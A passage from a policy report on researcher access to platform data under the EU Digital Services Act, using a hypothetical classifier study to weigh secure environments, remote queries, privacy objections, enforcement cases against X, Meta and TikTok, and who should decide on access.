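| Northmoor and Saltmere | 78 | 64 | 14 |
| Total | 175 | 150 | 25 |

The new table still shows that 86% of the flags on dialect messages were wrong. But if the researchers had already published the figures for Northmoor alone, readers could subtract them from the new table and recover the Saltmere row. The checker therefore needs a record of everything already released from the environment.

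Rules about small counts do not catch every leak. A list of words that often trigger the classifier might include a user's nickname, and a model trained on users' messages may have memorised some of those messages. Someone has to check each of these outputs individually, which takes time, so it is better for researchers to submit a few final tables than every intermediate one.

Output checking also gives the checker an early look at the findings. If Pigeon's own staff did the checking, they could delay an embarrassing table and cite privacy as the reason. The coordinator could reduce that risk by writing the checking rules and a deadline for each decision into the request.

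### Sending the code to the data

With remote queries, researchers write a program, the platform runs it on its own servers, and the researchers receive only the answer. The best-known trials came out of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand to tackle extremist content online. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software, PySyft.

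*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial at the French video site Dailymotion. The company loaded data on its videos, including how strongly its algorithm had recommended each one, onto a secure server. It gave the researchers invented data so that they could develop their code. The researchers then submitted the code and explained that they wanted to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found no disproportionate boost for highly suggestive videos.

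LinkedIn also took part, with a dataset of about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP, which provided the differential privacy software. Each row recorded the post at the top of someone's feed in one session. LinkedIn required noise in the answers and set the privacy budget, the total epsilon the researchers could use. OpenMined reports that LinkedIn's algorithm spread attention more evenly than Dailymotion's, which gave 75% of recommendations to a tenth of the videos.

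*Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's own case study, reports that four outside researchers in all used the system at the two companies before the first phase ended in November 2023. It concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. This evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. As Beers and Toner note, the companies could refuse any question, so the trials do not show what would happen with one they disliked. The questions could also be answered by counting, without anyone having to interpret language, for example to decide whether a sentence was a joke.

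Remote queries also make some mistakes harder to notice. Researchers who never see individual records may not realise that half of them are missing, as happened with Facebook's data on shared links.

PySyft is free, but the work needed to use it costs money. According to the case study, the software was not yet ready for trials on private data without OpenMined's help. OpenMined says Microsoft pledged $500,000 to support research with these techniques on recommendation systems. That figure gives a rough idea of the scale of funding, but not of what one study costs.

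### Can a platform prove which model it tested?

Researchers who test a hidden classifier have to trust that it is the same one applied to users. Pigeon could fix the dialect fault in a separate copy and let the researchers test only that copy.

One partial answer is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps its contents hidden and certifies which code it has run. Beers and Toner describe a trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The enclave hid the institute's biology questions from Anthropic and Anthropic's model from the institute, and both had to approve the code. Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours. The trial was a rehearsal that used public questions and GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download. Pigeon's researchers could use the same arrangement to keep their test sentences secret, so that Pigeon could not train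 its classifier to pass.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a classifier it might work like this:

1. Pigeon publishes a fingerprint of its model, a short code that would change if the model did.
2. The researchers submit a sentence, and Pigeon returns a score of 0.86 with a proof.
3. The researchers' software confirms that the model with that fingerprint produced the score, without learning any of the model's weights.

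Nobody appears to have used such a proof on a working moderation classifier. Beers and Toner list zero-knowledge proofs among the techniques that OpenMined draws on, but they describe safeguards against swapping models or deleting records as possible future features. The proof would also tie the score only to the fingerprint, not to what happens on the live service.

As a simpler check, Pigeon's researchers could pick some messages that the public database records as automatically removed for self-harm and have the supposed live model score them again. Every score should be above the 0.8 threshold. If many were lower, Pigeon would have to explain whether it had updated the model since or supplied a different one.

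### The first year of applications

Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers in the spring of 2025. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* reports that 103 of them planned to apply under the new procedure within the first 12 months, with 602 applications between them.

The regulation took effect on 29 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. In mid-September, Weller reported that none had been approved. According to Bruns's summary of her talk, coordinators ask several rounds of questions before considering approval, expect recognised information-security standards, and require a separate application for each platform.

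*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first applications, which was rejected. The team wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including user-reported posts and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened and received the Irish coordinator's rejection on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, it did not justify the data and periods requested or show that the team could keep the data secure.

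Goanta and Iamnitchi worked full time at a university, but their application did not prove it because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Their security plans followed standards that had been good enough for research grants. They accept much of the blame for the application's problems, though they applied before the coordinators published much of their guidance. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure for the whole institution, involving its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

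Not every university can offer that kind of help. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 85% of respondents had access to technical specialists and 85% to an ethics committee, but only 74% had legal or contractual support. Pierri and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win funding and need funding to get through the application for data. Van de Kerkhof calculates that the process can take 150 working days if the platform objects and the dispute goes to mediation, and a researcher's contract may end before then.

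Researchers request public data from the platforms themselves, and access to it has been uneven too. Bruns reports that X rejects about three-quarters of applications while TikTok approves about three-quarters. The Commission fined X in its first decision against a platform for breaking the DSA, and the case covered researchers' access to public data.

Being strict at first is defensible when the data may include messages about suicide, and a few weak early applications do not show that the system cannot work. But until an application is approved, nobody knows how a coordinator will apply Article 9(5) to private messages, or whether a platform's environment will be good enough for the research.

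### A plan for the dialect study

Pigeon's researchers should ask for a secure processing environment run by an outside operator, and put as few messages in it as possible. They can use remote queries and invented sentences for the rest of their work.

The researchers can count the dialect messages remotely by running their software on Pigeon's servers. The software would label all one million messages and return only the total, which the researchers would then correct for the software's errors. Noise would barely affect a total that large.

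Two fluent readers would work in the secure environment. Pigeon would supply the 1,000 messages it flagged and 1,000 it did not, shuffled, each with its own code and no score, so the readers could not tell which it had flagged. Both readers would judge every message, asking for the surrounding conversation only when they could not decide without it. At half a minute per message, this would take them about 33 hours between them.

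This sample is far too small to measure how many cries for help the classifier misses. To test for those misses, the researchers would run the classifier inside the environment on the messages they invented.

A transfer under contract would also let researchers read the 1,000 messages flagged for self-harm, but it would leave copies on a university's computers. Allowing only remote queries would better protect the people who wrote them, but a language model would then have to judge the messages and might make the same mistakes with idiom as the classifier. An auditor could read everything but might publish only an opinion on whether Pigeon had complied with the law.

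Using an outside operator creates another copy of the messages. This is acceptable because there are 2,000 short messages with no account names, and the arrangement keeps Pigeon away from the logs and output checks of a study that may embarrass it.

The readers are the main privacy risk, because people fluent in a small dialect may know who wrote the messages. The researchers should recruit readers from different towns and let them skip any message whose author they think they recognise. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, and the application should say so.

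Other people also need a way to check the verdicts. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that peer reviewers cannot see data that the contract reserves for the research team. The researchers could name a second, independent group in the original application and have it judge 200 of the messages before access ends. They could then publish how often the two groups agreed, along with their code and most of the test sentences.

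The researchers can begin without waiting for the coordinator. If they post the invented sentences from test accounts, they can see within days whether Pigeon hides the harmless ones. A clear difference in how Pigeon treats the dialect and the standard language would give them evidence for the hardest part of the application, showing why they need to read anyone's real messages.

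## Who decides when a platform refuses on privacy grounds

Suppose the coordinator approves the dialect study and asks Pigeon to place 2,000 messages in a secure processing environment. Pigeon objects that people wrote some of these messages at the worst moments of their lives and never agreed to let a university read them. Under the DSA, Pigeon does not make the final decision. Its objection can change how the researchers see the messages and how many they see, but it probably cannot stop the study.

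### The two grounds in Article 40(5)

The text of the DSA published by the Council of the European Union (2022) gives a platform 15 days after receiving a request to ask the coordinator to amend it. The platform may do this only if it does not have access to the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in "the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets".

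Users' privacy is not among the grounds a platform can cite under Article 40(5). The omission looks deliberate, because Article 40(2), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires regulators to respect both personal data and confidential information when they collect data themselves, while Article 40(5) mentions only confidential information. For research, the DSA deals with privacy earlier, when applicants have to show that they can protect personal data and the coordinator chooses the form of access.

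Article 40 also has no procedure for a flat refusal. A platform that requests an amendment must propose another way to give access, or other data sufficient for the study. The delegated regulation treats commercial objections similarly. According to the European Commission, they can justify stricter security but do not automatically justify withholding the data.

A platform may claim to lack the data, for example because they don't exist or because encryption prevents it from reading them. The coordinator then checks whether the platform has substantiated the claim and whether the problem is permanent. Pigeon could truthfully say that it has no column showing who speaks the dialect, but it could truthfully claim to lack the messages it hid last month only if it had deleted them.

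### The platforms' best counter-argument

A lawyer for Pigeon could reply that a message about suicide is confidential information. The words "in particular" show that trade secrets are only one example. Article 42(5), which lets platforms cut passages from published audit reports, refers to "confidential information of that provider or of the recipients of the service". The lawyer would argue that if users can have confidential information in Article 42, they can have it in Article 40 too.

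This reading is plausible for closed groups and chatbot conversations, but less so for a message in a group that anyone can join. Article 40(2) mentions personal data separately, which weakens this reading but does not rule it out, because plenty of personal data is not confidential.

Winning the argument would not help Pigeon much, because the coordinator would still ask whether Pigeon had substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how much the conditions in the request already reduced that risk. The dialect study involves 2,000 short messages without account names, in an environment the researchers cannot copy from. Pigeon would have to explain what serious risk remained and propose an alternative.

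The GDPR gives Pigeon a better argument against an excessive request. Reed Smith's *Bridging frameworks* and Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025) point out that the DSA leaves the GDPR's limits in place, so if a coordinator demanded every message that dialect speakers had sent in a year, Pigeon could argue that its legal obligation covered only the messages the study needed. This argument fails if the request is already limited to what the study needs.

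No court has yet ruled on these questions. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*, a summary updated in October, that the courts have not discussed how the DSA overlaps with other EU law. The EDPB cannot settle the meaning of Article 40(5) either, and it acknowledged in its draft guidelines that interpreting the DSA is a matter for the authorities that apply it and the EU courts. For now, the most defensible reading is that privacy limits how much data researchers can access and on what conditions, and that a platform which thinks a request is unlawful should say so to the coordinator or a court.

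### How long a dispute can take

Articles 7 and 13 of the delegated regulation count in working days, while Article 40 of the DSA counts in ordinary days:

| Step | Time limit | Days since the application |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator assesses the application and sends the request | 80 working days | 112 |
| The platform asks for an amendment | 15 days | 127 |
| The coordinator decides | 15 days | 142 |
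| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 149 |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 177 |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days | 233 |

With public holidays, this comes to about eight months, or about 166 working days, slightly more than the 150 that Van de Kerkhof calculated. The process can also take longer, because the coordinator can extend its first deadline, the platform gets a further period to deliver the data, and either side can go to court at any point.

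Mediation can delay the coordinator's decision but not overturn it. The platform pays for the mediation. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and the researchers can join only if the coordinator invites them. Either party can end the talks early, and if they fail, the coordinator's decision stands. A coordinator who suspects that Pigeon is stalling can decline mediation and avoid a delay of up to 12 weeks.

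If Pigeon still withheld the messages, the case would go to the European Commission, the only body that can fine a very large platform for breaking Article 40. According to Peers, fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Evidence can also be lost while a dispute continues. Suppose Pigeon deletes hidden messages after 90 days. Mediation can end about 120 days after the coordinator sends the request, and by then Pigeon could truthfully say it no longer had even the messages written just before the request. The researchers should ask the coordinator to require Pigeon to draw the sample immediately and keep it sealed until the dispute is over.

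No applications had been approved by mid-September, so it was still unclear how coordinators would respond if a platform objected on privacy grounds. Goanta and Iamnitchi's application was rejected even though two members of their team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official who says the process is improving as researchers get more guidance and help from their peers.

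### Disputes over what counts as data

A platform can avoid much of this procedure by arguing that what the researchers want is not data. Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, examined ten submissions to the consultation on the delegated regulation, covering 15 of the 25 services then designated, along with the data catalogues that platforms have published since November 2025. Annabell found that platforms narrow "data" to predefined sets of numbers that they have aggregated and anonymised.

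The companies disagreed about what data they should have to share. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw, quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that platforms should not have to create new data and questioned whether researchers were competent to handle the data they received. The catalogues from TikTok, Amazon and Temu mostly listed metrics, whereas the one from Zalando, a fashion retailer, included documents on how it moderates content.

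The narrow definition has some basis in privacy, because an aggregated, anonymised dataset exposes fewer people. For the dialect study, however, it would have the same effect as a refusal, because totals cannot show whether "I died" was a joke. It is also hard to reconcile with the delegated regulation, whose examples include archives of moderated content. Annabell's evidence covers what platforms argued and advertised, and they may concede more when a coordinator sends a binding request. Meta's point about new data also has some merit, because Pigeon should not have to guess the ethnicity of 50 million people so that a university can study a thousand messages. The researchers can run their own dialect software instead.

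### Cambridge Analytica

Platforms' own history gives them a good reason to hesitate before sharing data with academics. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed it, but Facebook's rules at the time also let it collect their friends' information. Facebook later estimated that the app might have collected data on 87 million people, nearly all of whom had never heard of it.

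Kogan's company passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015 and accepted assurances that the recipients had deleted the data. The story became a worldwide scandal in March 2018. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion and ordered it to run a stricter privacy programme.

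The case shows that a university post does not guarantee good conduct and that a promise to delete data gives little protection if nobody checks. It is a strong argument for giving researchers access in a secure environment instead of transferring the data to them under contract. It also shows how much harm can come to people who are merely connected to a participant, such as the sister in the earlier example.

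The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a poor argument for letting platforms decide whether privacy justifies refusing researchers data. Facebook itself set the rules that allowed Aleksandr Kogan's app to collect data on users' friends, and no outside authority examined his project. The EU Digital Services Act's conditions on commercial independence, data security and proportionality address much of what went wrong.

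### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Two years after the fine, Facebook cited the FTC's order when it shut out researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory. They studied political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers installed, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. In October 2020 Facebook told the team to stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, including those of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, which also cut off their access to Facebook's own research tools.

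Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not installed it or agreed to the study. Those people were advertisers, whose names appear on the advertisements they pay for, rather than ordinary users like those whose data Cambridge Analytica obtained. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about volunteers' friends.

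Within days, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He added that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a "pretext" for other aims.

Facebook had a legitimate interest in checking the extension, since such software can read whatever is on a user's screen and an update could change what it collects. That interest would have justified inspecting the code or asking for an independent review of each new version. It does not explain why the company closed the researchers' accounts after an outside review had found no privacy problem. The project had also exposed faults in how Facebook labelled political advertising, and for that reason alone someone else should have made the decision.

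### Meta and TikTok

The European Commission has since examined similar disputes under the DSA, but only over public data, which researchers request from the platform itself. In October 2025, it announced its provisional view that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the companies' procedures and tools added barriers that left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

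Meta denied breaking the law. TikTok argued that easing its safeguards would bring the DSA into conflict with the GDPR. This argument has some merit because the GDPR protects personal data even in public posts, and someone who posts a joke for strangers may not expect a university to store it for years. That could justify checks on researchers' security or a duty to remove posts that users delete, but not giving researchers unreliable data, which misleads them without protecting anyone.

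Privacy alone also doesn't easily explain why TikTok has different rules for different kinds of researcher. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a group that monitors elections and online debate, complained that TikTok confined civil society organisations to a "clean room" that prevented meaningful analysis. TikTok was the only platform in the group's comparison to vary access by type of organisation. It should instead assess each applicant's safeguards. Even if universities usually have ethics committees and stronger data security, as TikTok might argue, a small charity with good security poses less risk than a careless university.

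### The fine on X

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that €40 million of this was for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

X rejected researchers based outside the EU, citing data protection. The Commission replied that the research must concern risks in the EU, but the researchers can be anywhere. If sending data abroad requires GDPR safeguards, X must arrange them.

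X's price list is the best evidence that privacy was not the real obstacle. The access X offered to approved researchers was equivalent to a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. Since X offered to sell posts to customers around the world, it could hardly claim that sharing them with a university in Canada was too great a risk to the people who wrote them.

Much of the rest of X's conduct looks like neglect. X told the Commission that three part-time employees assessed researchers' applications for data access. X sometimes asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It approved nobody before 26 January 2024, five months after the duty began, and had rejected about 95% of applications by May 2024 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

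The decision also covers scraping, the use of software to copy public pages. The Commission found that X's terms of service could not forbid scraping by researchers who meet the DSA's conditions, though those researchers must still keep the data secure. Under that rule, a platform that objects to a particular project would have to identify a fault in the project's safeguards. Facebook failed to do this with the Ad Observatory.

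Marsh and Seiling expect platforms to cite applicants' data protection measures more often as grounds for refusal, now that the Commission has rejected several of X's other reasons. They add that it is still unclear how a researcher should challenge an unfounded refusal. A refusal over security may be justified, so someone will have to examine the applicant's security arrangements in each case.

### What happened to these cases in 2026

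X had to propose remedies. In June, the board of national coordinators considered its plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the plan anyway in July, after clarifying several points. X promised free access, faster screening and terms that let eligible researchers scrape data. It has six months to carry out the plan, followed by an independent audit.

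X is also trying to overturn the fine in court. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the challenge. A committee of the US House of Representatives released a copy of the decision imposing the fine in January, and the Commission later published the 181-page document, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

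The cases against Meta and TikTok have moved more slowly. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. They cover how users report content and appeal against moderation, but not researchers' access to data. TikTok settled a separate complaint about advertising in December 2025, but the investigation into its treatment of researchers continued, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

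A researcher whom X wrongly turned away in late 2023 therefore waited about two years for a finding that X had broken the law, and X has until January 2027 to fix the violation. The eight months for a dispute over private data look short by comparison. The coordinator decides on private data before access begins, whereas the platform makes the first decision on public data and the Commission may correct it much later.

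### Britain's proposed intermediary

The UK can create a similar right of access but does not yet have a working system. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that require online services to give information to researchers studying online safety. Ministers could use these regulations to decide who vets researchers, how to protect personal data and what happens when a company refuses.

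In September 2026 an expert taskforce recommended three routes to social media data, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026). The taskforce wants clearer legal guidance on scraping public pages, common standards for users who donate their own data, and a new intermediary established by law. The intermediary would accredit researchers, oversee data handling and arrange secure access.

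The first two routes reduce the number of disputes because neither depends on the platform's approval of each project. But they would not reliably give researchers the hidden messages. The intermediary would have to get those from Pigeon, and without the legal power to require Pigeon to hand them over, it could accredit a flawless project and still not receive them.

### Stalled bills and free speech in the United States

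Congress has considered a comparable system for years without adopting it. Senators from both parties first proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would review research projects, the FTC would set privacy and security conditions, and platforms would then have to supply the data. Separating these roles is sensible because the people who judge whether a study is worthwhile may know little about re-identification.

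Some states have instead required platforms to publish reports about their moderation. These laws have faced challenges under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. A 2022 California law required large social networks to report to the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court found that those provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies state opinions on controversial subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them. X has also challenged a similar law in New York.

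In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to show in a feed can be protected expression. It sent the disputes over Texas and Florida laws back to the lower courts without a final ruling.

Researcher access may be easier to defend than California's reports, because giving a vetted researcher existing records of scores and flags does not require Pigeon to define hate speech or take a public position. But a platform could argue that constant scrutiny puts pressure on its editorial choices, and a court might agree if a state chose researchers for political reasons. Until legislators require access, most American researchers can get data only if platforms choose to share it. People who sue can get much more, as the publishers did when a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations.

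### Comparing the decision-makers

In voluntary programmes such as Anthropic's pilot, companies decide whether and how outsiders see private data. Public authorities decide under the DSA, and an independent intermediary could do so under proposals like the British one. In 2022 a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, also recommended an independent body to stand between platforms and researchers.

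| Test | Company | Public authority | Independent intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Judges research that may embarrass it | Independent of platforms by law, but exposed to political pressure | Depends on who pays for it and appoints its board |
| Competence on privacy | Knows its own data best | Varies, though it can consult data protection authorities | Could employ specialists who see many projects |
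| Speed | Fast if willing, with no deadline if not | Up to about eight months for a disputed request | Could reuse checks and contracts, but takes years to set up |
| Liability for a leak | Carries much of the risk, so it has a reason to refuse | Platform and researchers answer for their own failures | Would share liability if it stored the data |
| Users' say | Little beyond the terms of service | A public notice and the right to complain | Could reserve seats for users |

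Access is fastest when companies decide. Anthropic's outside groups began work in February, and the company published results in August. A disputed DSA request can take longer than that before researchers see any data. But Anthropic chose the groups and could have declined to run the pilot. Voluntary programmes suit questions that a company is happy to have answered, and the dialect study's question may not be one of them.

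Coordinators have the strongest formal independence. The DSA forbids them to take instructions from any government or company, and they have no classifier of their own to defend. Their expertise in privacy is less certain. The delegated regulation allows but does not require them to consult data protection authorities and independent experts. They should always do so when a request includes messages about suicide, and early enough to avoid adding to the 80 days.

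An intermediary could build experience that a university or a small regulator lacks. It could keep one well-tested secure environment instead of asking every applicant to design one, which would have helped Goanta and Iamnitchi. But it would hold sensitive data from many platforms, which would attract thieves, so it should store each dataset separately and only for as long as the project needs it.

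Liability affects all three, because the party that pays for a leak has the strongest motive to refuse. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation from an organisation whose breach of the rules harmed them, unless it proves it was not responsible. The university would be the more likely defendant if a researcher photographed a message from Ines, the nurse, while Pigeon would be if it had left her name in the file. The original US draft went further and would have shielded platforms from lawsuits over data they released as the law required. This would remove a reason to refuse, but a blanket shield could leave Ines with nobody to sue after a careless release.

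Users have the least influence under every arrangement. Article 40(10) of the DSA lets them intervene by giving information to a coordinator, who can investigate and must end access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions. The researcher can respond before access ends. Ines could use this process only if she learned that the study included her messages and that something had gone wrong.

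Health research in England has a better model. Researchers who want confidential patient records without patients' consent apply to an authority that takes advice from a group with lay members. A coordinator could ask a similar panel to comment on the dialect study before approving it. The panel should include people who speak the dialect and people who have written about suicidal thoughts online. Neither Pigeon nor the researchers can say for them whether they would accept two strangers reading such messages to find out why the classifier misses cries for help.

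The best arrangement for Pigeon would be for the coordinator to decide, after hearing from the panel and the data protection authority, and for an intermediary to run the secure environment. Pigeon would have 15 days to point out risks that only it could know about, such as a public dataset that someone could match with the sample. If it identified such a risk, the coordinator could remove a column or reduce the sample.
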